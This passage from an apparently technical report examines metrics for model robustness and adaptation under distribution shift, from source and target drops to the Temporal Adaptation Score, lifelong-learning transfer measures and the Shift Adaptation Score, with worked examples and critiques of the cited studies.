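In the "unobserved" scenario, a developer who looks only at the source drop sees a 15-point improvement and has no reason to suspect a problem, although a model trained on the target data would do even better. In the "observed" scenario, the developer sees a large drop, but the model already does better than one trained on the target data. This can happen by chance, or because the target data are hard to learn from. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model trained on elementary mathematics that solves the few easy problems in a graduate-level test. A model trained only on graduate-level problems might never learn to solve even those.

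### Results from seven language tasks

To measure a target drop, researchers need enough labelled data to train a model in every domain, but many robustness benchmarks provide only a test set for the target. Calderon and colleagues therefore assembled a benchmark of seven tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions and writing summaries. Each task has five or six domains, such as book reviews and airline reviews, with equal amounts of training data. They tested 21 models on more than 14,000 domain shifts. They fine-tuned the smaller models on the source domain and gave the large language models, such as GPT-4, a few worked examples from it in the prompt. For the large language models, A(s, t) is the score on domain t with examples from domain s.

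The table compares GPT-4 with the best fine-tuned model on three tasks. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the model finds the features that a reviewer mentions, such as a laptop's battery, and judges the reviewer's opinion of each.

| Task and model | Average within a domain | Average across domains | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
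|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Sentiment, GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment, fine-tuned | 74.4 | 47.2 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Aspect-based sentiment, GPT-4 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 6.9 |
| Question answering, fine-tuned | 83.7 | 83.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

On aspect-based sentiment, both models have an alarming worst source drop, which for GPT-4 is 28.9 points. But no shift gave GPT-4 a target drop above 6.9 points, so at least 22 of those 28.9 points must come from moving to a harder domain. The fine-tuned model did fail to carry over, with an average drop of about 27 points. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the same calculation can be used for any model.

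When researchers use every domain as both source and target, the average source drop equals the average target drop. Each domain's own score then enters both averages equally often, and moves to harder domains cancel out moves to easier ones. The choice between the two drops matters when researchers study one shift or a selection of difficult ones. Many robustness studies test models on "challenge sets" of deliberately hard examples and report the source drop, which, according to Calderon and colleagues, makes models look more fragile than they are.

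For fine-tuned models, differences in the in-domain difference explained between 75% and 96% of the variation in the source drop on five of the seven tasks. Some of this is built in, since the in-domain difference is one of the two parts of the source drop. But if a model's score in a new domain had nothing to do with how hard either domain was, the figure could not exceed about 60% with five or six domains. The reason it was higher is that models' scores in a new domain tended to follow the oracle's score there and were almost unrelated to their own scores at home. Calderon and colleagues show that this is also the condition under which the source drop varies more than the target drop. With s and t drawn independently,

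Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 × [Cov(A(s,t), A(t,t)) − Cov(A(s,t), A(s,s))]

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together. The source drop did vary more on all seven tasks, which makes it a less reliable guide when only a few shifts are available.

They also compared the word frequencies of each pair of domains. A measure of failure to carry over to a new domain should be larger when the two domains share less vocabulary. On every task, the fine-tuned models' target drop was more closely related to the difference in word frequencies than their source drop was. The relation was often weak, though. The correlation was 0.73 for sentiment but only 0.02 for question answering.

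The benchmark probably understates how severe shifts can be, because Calderon and colleagues kept the mix of labels the same in every domain. When they let the share of unanswerable questions vary, one large question-answering model's worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points, although its average drop hardly changed.

### The same comparison over time

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, applied the target drop to successive years. They trained models to predict 242 outcomes, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or a colonoscopy in the next three months, from the records of over 1.6 million patients. They counted an outcome as shifted in a given year if a model trained on that year's data predicted the outcome significantly better in that year than a model trained on the previous year's data. Of 1,010 combinations of outcome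 and year, 98 had shifted, and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

They then repeated the test with the source drop, checking whether last year's model did worse this year than last year. This flagged 72 combinations, only 37 of them among the 98. One of the 61 it missed was colonoscopy in 2020. The share of patients having the procedure fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, and the 2019 model ranked patients by risk more accurately in 2020 than in 2019. But the 2020 model was much better still, so this is an "unobserved" drop in real data. Conversely, a model for predicting slow blood clotting got worse between 2017 and 2018, but a model trained on 2018 data did about as well as the old one.

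Ji and colleagues treat such cases as errors of the source-drop test, perhaps caused by random fluctuation. They are right for their purpose of deciding when to update a model, since an update would not have helped. But someone deciding whether to keep trusting the predictions would still want to know that they had become less accurate.

A small target drop across all patients can also hide a large one for a few. The 2-point drop in the hospital example could be a 20-point drop for a tenth of the patients and none for the rest. Ji and colleagues trained a second model to find patients for whom the older model did worse, and checked the result on patients held out from that search. They found an affected group in 93% of the combinations.

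### How good is the oracle?

All of this depends on A(2,2), which varies with how the oracle is trained. Suppose hospital 2 has only a few hundred labelled scans and an oracle trained on them reaches 74%. The target drop is then −4 points and the in-domain difference is 16, so the original classifier seems to have generalised perfectly to a hospital whose scans are very difficult to classify. With many thousands of scans, the oracle might reach 86%, giving a target drop of 8 points and an in-domain difference of 4. Most of the loss would then count as failure, although neither the original classifier nor the patients had changed.

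Calderon and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same amount of training data in every domain. The in-domain difference still measures a domain's difficulty only for one learning method and one training set. For example, careless labelling of the training scans at hospital 2 would lower the oracle's score, and the drop would be indistinguishable from one caused by difficult patients.

### The Temporal Adaptation Score and its relatives

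Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use an oracle for each year to judge how a model ages. Their basic quantity is the *Temporal Transfer Ratio*, the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, divided by the accuracy of an oracle trained at τ:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

For the two hospitals, the same ratio is 78/80, or about 0.98. Iovine and colleagues describe the oracle's accuracy as the maximum achievable in that period. But they also cap the ratio at 1 for cases where the older model is more accurate than the oracle, and there would be no such cases if the oracle's accuracy were the maximum.

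Take an invented classifier trained in 2020, when its accuracy was 90%:

| Year | Classifier from 2020 | Oracle for that year | Ratio g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 88% | 89% | 0.99 |
| 2022 | 81% | 82% | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |
| 2024 | 80% | 88% | 0.91 |

The old classifier's accuracy fell by 7 points in 2022, but so did the oracle's, and the ratio of the two stayed at 0.99. In 2023 only the oracle's accuracy recovered, so that year's fall in the ratio shows a real failure of the old classifier to keep up with changes in the data.

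The *Temporal Adaptation Score* (TAS) summarises the following n years by dividing the model's average accuracy by the oracles' average accuracy:

TAS(t) = [(1/n) Σₖ A(t, t+k)] / [(1/n) Σₖ A(t+k, t+k)]

Here it is 81.25 / 86.25, or about 0.94.

The *Stability Horizon* is the number of years for which the ratio stays at or above a chosen threshold δ:

SH(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t, t+h) ≥ δ}

With δ = 0.9, the classifier passes in 2021 and 2022 and fails in 2023, so its horizon should be two years. But the formula uses the *last* year in which the ratio reaches the threshold, and the classifier narrowly passes again in 2024, so the formula gives a horizon of four years.

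The *Drift Horizon* is the time until changes in accuracy add up to more than a limit λ. Each year's change counts only as far as it exceeds a small tolerance ε:

S₀ = 0

Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

The Drift Horizon is the first h for which Sₕ is above λ. With ε = 2 points and λ = 15 points, the classifier's differences from its original 90% are 2, 9 and 14 points in the first three years. The running total S is 0, then 7, then 19, so it first passes λ in the third year and the Drift Horizon is three years.

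### Satellite images and school portraits

Iovine and colleagues tested these measures on models that classify land use in satellite images. They compared six training methods. *Fine-tuning* continues training the same network on each new year of data. *Synaptic Intelligence* does the same but discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier data. *ERM* is ordinary training on each year separately. The other three, CORAL, A-GEM and MoCo, are methods for handling data that changes or arrives continuously.

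| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | TAS | Stability Horizon | Drift Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| ERM | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
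| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |

MoCo has the highest ID accuracy but deteriorates badly over time, as both its OOD accuracy and its TAS show. Fine-tuning classifies slightly more future images correctly than Synaptic Intelligence, but its TAS is 4.2 points lower. This is because TAS compares each method with its own oracle, which is the same method trained up to the target year. Synaptic Intelligence has the weaker oracle, as its lower ID accuracy suggests, so its TAS is measured against a lower standard. If both methods were compared with one shared oracle, fine-tuning would score slightly higher, though a gap of 0.3 points may be due to chance.

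In the second test, the methods classified American high-school students as male or female from portraits taken between 1930 and 2013. All seven methods had similar average TAS, between 96.2% and 97.8%, but their TAS in the worst year ranged from 61.0% for A-GEM to 89.3% for MoCo. Around 1970, MoCo's accuracy dropped from about 99% on ID data to about 77% on OOD data, but its TAS was still near 90%. Iovine and colleagues conclude that the drop was largely due to harder data.

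If 77% is about 90% of what the oracles achieved, the oracles averaged about 86%. The 22-point loss then splits into an in-domain difference of 13 points and a target drop of 9, so difficulty was the larger cause, but not by much. The older model made errors on 23% of portraits, compared with 14% for the oracles, which is a bigger gap than the "90%" score suggests.

As further evidence, Iovine and colleagues mapped the portraits from each decade in two dimensions, using features extracted by a network. Male and female portraits formed separate clusters in 1955–1964 and overlapped more and more in later decades. This fits their explanation, but the overlap might also have grown because the network's features suit older portraits better.

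### Does the adaptation score measure adaptation?

The model in the numerator, A(t, t+k), stops learning at time t. Even a model fine-tuned on each new year's images enters the calculation as a series of frozen copies. The TAS therefore measures how well old knowledge transfers to later data, relative to an oracle. A system that recovered quickly by learning from its mistakes would get no credit for it. For the same reason, the results cannot support Iovine and colleagues' suggestion that apparent failures to generalise may often reflect "a slower but still effective adaptation process".

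The Drift Horizon has different problems. It has no oracle, so in the example above, the fall in 2022 added 7 points to the running total, although nearly all of that fall came from harder data. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of change. If a classifier's accuracy rose to 10 points above its starting level and stayed there, the total would pass the limit of 15 in the second year, as if the classifier had deteriorated. Iovine and colleagues call the change "statistically significant" once the total passes the limit, but the formula contains no significance test, and the tester picks the limit.

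The average Drift Horizons also need care. Iovine and colleagues followed each model for six years and recorded a 7 if it never crossed the limit. For fine-tuning, the ten values were 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7. The method crossed the limit in only two of the ten cases, so its average of 6.4 years consists mostly of placeholders. Iovine and colleagues read the similar averages of all six methods as evidence that adaptation stops working after about six years. The cap on follow-up is a simpler explanation, since an average can exceed 6 only if some of the values are 7s. A-GEM's average of 6.3 years is especially hard to take at face value because the method lost more than half its accuracy.

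The Stability Horizon does use the oracle, but its threshold in this experiment was lenient. With δ = 0.6, a model still counted as reliable even if it got 40% fewer images right than the oracle. A hospital would presumably choose a stricter threshold, which would give shorter horizons.

Developers cannot use either horizon as an advance warning. To calculate the Stability Horizon or the TAS for a model trained in 2026, a developer needs enough labelled data to train an oracle for each year from 2027 onwards. By then the developer could use the latest oracle instead. Iovine and colleagues present all their measures as retrospective and leave versions that work during deployment to future research.

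### Splitting a drop without an oracle

Hospitals often have enough labelled scans to test a classifier but too few to train one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a method for this situation that examines which patients account for the extra errors, rather than how well another model would have done.

Suppose the original classifier's errors, 10% at hospital 1 and 22% at hospital 2, break down like this:

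| Patients | Share at hospital 1 | Share at hospital 2 | Share in common mix | Errors at hospital 1 | Errors at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine adults | 80% | 40% | 67% | 5% | 8% |
| Complex adults | 20% | 40% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Children | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 28% |

The "common mix" contains only kinds of patient that both hospitals treat. If p and q are the shares of a group at the two hospitals, its weight in the mix is proportional to pq / (p + q). The method then goes from 10% to 22% in three steps:

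1. Give hospital 1 the common mix of patients. Errors rise from 10% to 13.3%, because complex cases are now more frequent. This step accounts for 3.3 points.
2. Keep the mix and move to hospital 2. Errors rise to 16.3%. Similar patients now get more wrong diagnoses, so the relation between scan and disease must have changed. This adds 3.0 points.
3. Switch to hospital 2's actual patients. Errors rise to 22%, mainly because of the children, whom the classifier never saw in training. This adds the remaining 5.7 points.

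Real scans do not come sorted into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train an extra classifier to predict which hospital each scan came from. Scans whose hospital is harder to predict get more weight in the common mix.

The researchers tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education, which affects employment and differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and answers, and a model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger. The method attributed most of the loss to kinds of people missing from the training data, and collecting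 data on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were only under-represented, the method attributed more of the loss to the first step, and giving the existing records of older people more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method complements the oracle but cannot replace it. Its first step measures difficulty for this classifier, and the complex cases might be easy for another. It also works best with tables of data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which describes a related method, recommends first reducing images and text to a small number of features, and says that analysing them directly needs more work.

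### Learning, potential and retention

So far the classifier has stayed the same while the data changed. When developers update the classifier, they usually update the test set too, so a better score might come from a better model or from easier tests. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for medical devices. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the paper does not represent the agency's policy.

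Let S(M|D) be the score of model M on test set D, and let V number the successive versions of both. *Learning* compares the new model with the old one on the new data, and *potential* compares the old model's scores on the old and the new data:

learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

potential = S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

The observed change is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the old data. Subtracting and adding the old model's score on the new data gives

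S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1})
= [S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)] − [S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)]
= learning − potential

Burgon and colleagues illustrate the point with two models whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update:

| | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data | Learning | Potential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
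| Scenario B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

In scenario A the update did not improve the model, and the score rose because the new test set was easier. In scenario B the test sets were equally hard for the old model, so the whole gain came from the update. The two scenarios cannot be distinguished from the scores of 0.6 and 0.8 alone.

The arithmetic is the same as for source and target drops. If the 80% classifier at hospital 2 were an updated version of the original, potential would be the source drop of 12 points, learning would be the target drop of 2 points, and the observed change would be 2 − 12 = −10 points. But learning, unlike the TAS, measures adaptation, because the new model has used data from the changed conditions and the old model serves as the frozen copy.

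However, the term "potential" is misleading because it suggests an improvement that the update could have made. It measures only how much worse the old model performs on the new data than on the old. If the new scans are too blurred for anyone to read, potential will be high, but no amount of training will achieve it. A gap between learning and potential can therefore mean that the update was poor or that the data is difficult, and an independent oracle is supposed to distinguish the two.

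*Retention* is a weighted average of the new model's scores on all the earlier test sets. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by a constant factor, which Burgon and colleagues set to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. With three earlier test sets, the weights are 0.51 for the latest, 0.31 for the one before and 0.19 for the oldest. If the model scores 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 on them, in that order, its retention is about 0.77.

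Burgon and colleagues tried the measures in three simulations, in which a network learned to detect disease in X-rays. In each, they trained an initial model and updated it four times. Every version had 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They repeated each simulation 25 times. They created the shifts by changing the mix of patients from different image collections and types of X-ray equipment.

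- **A gradual shift between two populations.** Potential was highest at the first update, when the second population appeared. Learning followed potential closely, and both performance and retention stayed fairly stable.
- **The same shift with a restricted model.** The researchers froze all but the last layer of the network after the initial training. Learning fell short of potential at every update and performance gradually declined, while retention stayed fairly stable.
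- **A faster shift across three populations.** Potential and learning jumped whenever a new population arrived, at the first and third updates, and dipped in between. Performance was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that easier data had helped. At the third update performance fell but retention rose.

Comparing the first two simulations shows why the restricted model declined. The unrestricted network, which in effect served as an oracle, kept up with the same shift, so the data cannot have been too hard and the frozen layers must have been responsible. Burgon and colleagues say that the gap between learning and potential reveals the cause, but by the equation above, performance falls if and only if learning is smaller than potential, so the gap only restates the decline.

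Measuring retention also requires a comparison with earlier scores. A model that has always scored 0.7 on the oldest test set and one that has dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 now have the same score, but only the second has forgotten anything. Measures of forgetting, which researchers developed for systems that learn continually, subtract the later score from the earlier one.

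## How is a system scored when it keeps learning after a change?

A system that learns during use has no single score under new conditions, because its performance depends on how much it has learned by the time of the test. The second classifier in the scanner example classified 90% of patients correctly before its hospital replaced the scanner, 60% in the week of the change, and 88% ten weeks later. A plot of these scores over time is called a *recovery curve*.

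### Reading a recovery curve

Researchers usually take four quantities from the curve. The *immediate drop* is the last score before the change minus the first score after it, here 90% − 60% = 30 points. The *lowest point* here is that first score after the change, 60%, but other systems reach theirs later, for example because the first few new cases they learn from are unusual. The *final level* is the score at the end of the observation period, here 88%. The *time to recover* is how long the system takes to get back to a chosen target. The classifier recovers before week 20 if the target is 85%, but not if it is 90%.

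The immediate drop measures robustness. Recovery time is hard to use in practice as a measure of adaptation, although it seems the natural one. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran into this difficulty in its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2018. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers counted the experience a system needed to regain its earlier level after each drop, then fitted a line through the counts. If a classifier took 10, 8 and 6 weeks to recover from three successive scanner changes, the slope would be −2 weeks per change, meaning that it recovered faster each time.

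The measure failed, partly because some systems never regained their earlier level and so had no recovery time. Scores also fluctuated so much that Baker and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system had recovered, and the slope compounded the errors in the individual recovery times. The researchers left the measure out of their final set.

### Forgetting and transfer

A recovery curve shows performance only under the new conditions. But the hospital may still use an old scanner, and a classifier that has adapted to the new one may have become worse at reading the old one's images. To detect this, researchers test the system on every dataset it has encountered, and often on datasets it hasn't encountered yet.

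Let A(1:n, t) be the accuracy on data t of a system that has trained on datasets 1 to n in order. Suppose the classifier from hospital 1 goes on to train at hospital 2 and then at hospital 3:

| Trained at | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 | Tested at hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hospital | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hospital 1 | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | 84% | 82% | 73% |
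| Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 | 80% | 79% | 85% |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed three measures in 2017 that many later studies of continual learning use. With N datasets and b(t) for the accuracy of an untrained system on data t, they are:

average accuracy = (1/N) Σₜ A(1:N, t)

backward transfer = (1/(N−1)) Σₜ [A(1:N, t) − A(1:t, t)], for t from 1 to N−1

forward transfer = (1/(N−1)) Σₜ [A(1:t−1, t) − b(t)], for t from 2 to N

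Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (80 + 79 + 85)/3, or about 81%. Backward transfer is the average change from the score just after training on each earlier hospital's data to the score in the last row. Here it is [(80 − 90) + (79 − 82)]/2 = −6.5 points, so the classifier has forgotten some of what it learned. Forward transfer is the average gap between the score just before training on each later hospital's data and the baseline of 50%. Here it is [(78 − 50) + (73 − 50)]/2 = 25.5 points.

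Like the absolute drop, backward transfer favours a classifier that never worked well, so it should be reported with average accuracy. The name "forward transfer" is misleading because the metric measures how well old knowledge carries over before any new training, not whether that knowledge helps the classifier learn faster at hospital 2. Its first term, 78 − 50, is A(1,2), the OOD score from the original example, minus a constant.

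### The five lifelong-learning measures

The teams in the Lifelong Learning Machines programme worked with household robots, drones, simulated cars, exploration games and the strategy game StarCraft II. The teams had no common score, so Baker and colleagues compared each system only with itself or with a specialist system on the same task. Each test alternated between *learning blocks*, in which the system trained on one task, and *evaluation blocks*, in which the researchers froze it and tested it on all tasks.

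In the formulas below, A(1:n, t) is the score on task t after n learning blocks, and may be a game reward instead of an accuracy. The first three measures use these evaluation scores:

performance maintenance = average of A(1:n, t) − A(1:m, t)

forward transfer = average of A(1:n, t) / A(1:n−1, t), for tasks the system has not yet trained on

backward transfer = average of A(1:n, t) / A(1:n−1, t), for tasks it has trained on before

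In performance maintenance, m is the latest block in which the system trained on task t, and n is any later block on another task. The other two measures compare the system with a *single-task expert*, a model trained on one task only, which makes it a kind of oracle. Let L and E be the scores of the lifelong learner and the expert during training on a task:

relative performance = ΣL / ΣE

sample efficiency = (L_max / E_max) × (n_E / n_L)

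L_max and E_max are the highest smoothed scores the two reach, and n_L and n_E are the amounts of experience they need to reach them. Both measures are averages over tasks. A system passes on performance maintenance if it scores above 0, and on each of the other four if it scores above 1.

For the three hospitals, accuracy at hospital 1 falls to 6 and then 10 points below its level after training there, an average change of −8 points. Accuracy at hospital 2 falls 3 points below its level after training there. Performance maintenance is the average of −8 and −3, or −5.5 points. The forward-transfer ratios are 78/50, 70/50 and 73/70, which average 1.33. The backward-transfer ratios are 84/90, 80/84 and 79/82, which average 0.95. The classifier therefore passes on forward transfer but fails on both measures of forgetting, performance maintenance and backward transfer.

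Suppose the classifier scores 76%, 82% and 85% at three checkpoints while training at hospital 3, and an expert model trained only there scores 60%, 75% and 84%. Relative performance for that hospital is the ratio of their summed scores, 243/219, or about 1.11. If the classifier reaches its best score after 2,000 scans and the expert after 3,000, sample efficiency is (85/84) × (3,000/2,000), or about 1.5.

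However, a system can pass on sample efficiency because it stops improving early. If it stopped at 60% after 1,000 scans, its sample efficiency would be (60/84) × (3,000/1,000), or about 2.1, even though the expert was far more accurate. Something similar may have happened in StarCraft II, where one early version of the system had a sample efficiency of 12.2 but a relative performance of 0.91, below the expert's level.

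Ratios also grow very large when the starting score is small. The car and drone systems had forward-transfer values of about 10 to 12. A value of 10 could mean a rise from 5% to 50% or from 0.5% to 5%. Baker and colleagues offer an alternative called a contrast, (a − b)/(a + b), which lies between −1 and 1 for positive scores, but the contrast is still 0.82 for both of those rises.

### Trade-offs in the five case studies

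Baker and colleagues compared 18 configurations, each a version of a system tested on a particular schedule. Significantly more than half (13) passed on forward transfer, but only 3 passed on performance maintenance. They connect this to the *stability–plasticity* trade-off, the idea that a system that readily learns new things tends to lose old ones. However, the pass marks differ in difficulty. A system must, on average, forget nothing to pass on performance maintenance, and Baker and colleagues concede that this standard can penalise systems too heavily.

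In the drone experiment, removing a component that consolidates memories lowered forward transfer from 11.7 to 10.5 and raised performance maintenance from 0.56 to 1.68. This fits the idea of a trade-off, since the component had helped with new tasks but worsened performance on old ones.

The driving experiment is harder to reconcile with it. That system protects old knowledge by discouraging changes to important parts of its network. When the designers cut this protection to a tenth of its normal strength, performance maintenance rose from −2.7 to 0.3, although one would expect more forgetting. The evidence for the rise was borderline (p = 0.055). Relative performance improved from 1.57 to 2.07, while sample efficiency fell from 7.1 to 3.2. The designers had predicted that strong protection would do harm because each task in this test came up three times in short blocks, and protecting a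 half-learned task makes it harder to finish learning it the next time.

Baker and colleagues propose another trade-off, between learning quickly and retaining what was learned. Of two image classifiers for household robots, the one with the higher sample efficiency (3.4 versus 1.6) forgot far more (performance maintenance of −20.8 versus −0.4). When the team reduced forgetting in a robot that searched for objects, the robot's sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83, but the fall may be due to chance because the 1.88 figure had a standard deviation of 1.96.

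Across all the test runs, performance maintenance had a weak negative correlation with sample efficiency (−0.25) and almost none with forward transfer (0.06). The near-zero correlation with forward transfer is poor support for a general trade-off between stability and plasticity, at least as these measures capture them. However, pooling systems that do such different tasks could hide a trade-off within each system.

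The test schedule also affected the scores. The driving system's relative performance was 2.49 when it learned each task in one long block, and 1.85 when the researchers split the same amount of training into three shorter rounds. A lifelong-learning score therefore means little unless the order and length of the tasks are reported with it. The five measures also don't account for computing power, so a system could pass by using far more of it than its rivals.

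### Reactions to novelty

In lifelong learning, the tasks accumulate and the system has to remember them all. Other researchers study only how a system copes after a single sudden change, which they call a *novelty*. DARPA funded this work through its SAIL-ON programme (Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission from the programme, in which an AI system controls a fighter jet and must destroy an ammunition store defended by missiles. After the system has learned to do this, the testers increase the missiles' range. An ordinary system does not recognise the change and keeps sending jets that get shot down, whereas a better one should detect the novelty, work out what kind it is and adjust. The mission score is 1 for success, 0.5 for calling off the attack and 0 for failure.

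The programme's main measure of this adjustment was *novelty reaction performance*. Its usual form is a ratio:

novelty reaction performance = score of the tested system after the novelty / score of a baseline system before it

If the baseline succeeded in 80% of missions before the change and the tested system succeeds in 60% afterwards, the ratio is 0.75. The formula leaves out the tested system's own earlier score, so the ratio is the same whether that system fell from 95% or climbed from 30%. A very capable system could have a ratio above 1 without even detecting the novelty. The ratio shows how well the system performs after the change by a fixed standard, but not how much it adapted.

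Whether a change counts as a novelty also depends on the system. In *NovelGym*, a set of grid-world environments for testing such systems, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) give the example of flipping a room's layout. The flipped room is new to a system that has memorised the layout, but perhaps not to one that navigates by measuring distances to nearby objects. They therefore argue for comparing a novelty-aware system with an ordinary one of similar capabilities, so that testers don't mistake better sensors for better adaptation.

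### Two meanings of resilience

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced another grid world for such tests and defined four measures. *Resilience* is the trained agent's score after the novelty but before it adapts, minus the score of an agent that acts at random. *One-shot adaptive performance* is the score after one further episode. *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the score at which the agent finally settles, again minus the random agent's score. *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps the agent takes to settle, so a lower number is better, despite the name.

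One test of the measures used an agent that had to unlock a door to reach its goal. The agent trained for 500,000 steps with one key, and then the lock changed to fit the other key. Its resilience was 0.05, so at first it did little better than the random agent, which never scored. It scored 0.22 after one more episode and settled at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 more steps.

In his doctoral thesis, Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, defines resilience as the agent's best score before the novelty minus its score just afterwards. This reverses the meaning of the number. Suppose a random agent scores 0.10 after the change:

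| Agent | Best score before | Score just after | Resilience in NovGrid | Resilience in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Fragile | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Never learned | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In this report's terms, resilience in NovGrid is OOD performance minus a constant, so higher is better, while in the thesis it is an absolute drop, so lower is better. The agent that never learned has the worst resilience of the three by NovGrid's definition and the best by the thesis's. Neither definition involves recovery, which is what NIST means by resilience.

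The thesis also shows that recovery times are hard to average. Its figures for adaptive efficiency leave out runs in which the agent failed to settle after the change. If one method adapts in 2 runs out of 10 after 100,000 steps and another adapts in all 10 after 200,000, the first looks twice as efficient. A fair comparison also requires the share of runs that adapted, which Balloch reports separately.

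When a change makes a task easier, a measure based on the drop in performance can miss a failure to adapt. In one of Balloch's tests, lava that used to end the game became safe to walk on, which opened a shorter route to the goal. DreamerV2, an established learning method, never found the new route. Such a method may lose no performance when the change arrives and so appear perfectly resilient.

### The Shift Adaptation Score

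The *Shift Adaptation Score* (SAS) of Wibowo and colleagues, mentioned earlier as an example of an index, combines several points on the recovery curve. To specify what has changed, they take one step of the interaction between agent and environment and write the joint probability of the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

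Each factor corresponds to one component that can change. In order, the components are the *initial state* in which an episode starts, the *observation mechanism* that determines what the agent perceives, the *policy implementation* that turns what it has learned into actions, the *transition dynamics* that determine what an action leads to, and the *reward mechanism*. A shift is a change in the rule behind a component, so obstacles that have always moved in a fixed pattern are not a shift.

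The score itself uses performance on a scale from 0 to 1, written Z. Z_pre and Z_post are the averages over a period before and a period after the shift. Z_min is the lowest value after the shift and Z_end the last one. The recovery gain Δ_rec is Z_end − Z_min. T_rec is the time the system takes to reach a set target after its lowest point, counted from the shift, and H_post is the length of the period after the shift. If the system never reaches the target, T_rec equals H_post. If its performance never falls below Z_pre, or stays at or above the target throughout, T_rec is 0. Then:

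Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] × (Z_post − Z_pre)

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

The numerator is high if the system performs well on average and at the end. The denominator penalises slow recovery, but the penalty shrinks if performance rises far above its lowest point or ends near the maximum.

Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO learn from what the current policy has just done. Each trained for 250 episodes before one component changed, and then continued for another 150. The measure of performance was the success rate and the recovery target was 0.90. The table gives the average SAS over five runs:

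| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Start on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | View displaced by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Coarser rounding of the values used to choose actions | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles start to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
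| Reward mechanism | New rewards for moving, collisions and success | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

No algorithm performs best under every shift. DQN performs best with moving obstacles, where PPO performs worst, and PPO performs best with the displaced view. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the rankings may be unreliable, especially the one for policy implementation. But the broader result supports Wibowo and colleagues' rule that a robustness claim should specify the shift.

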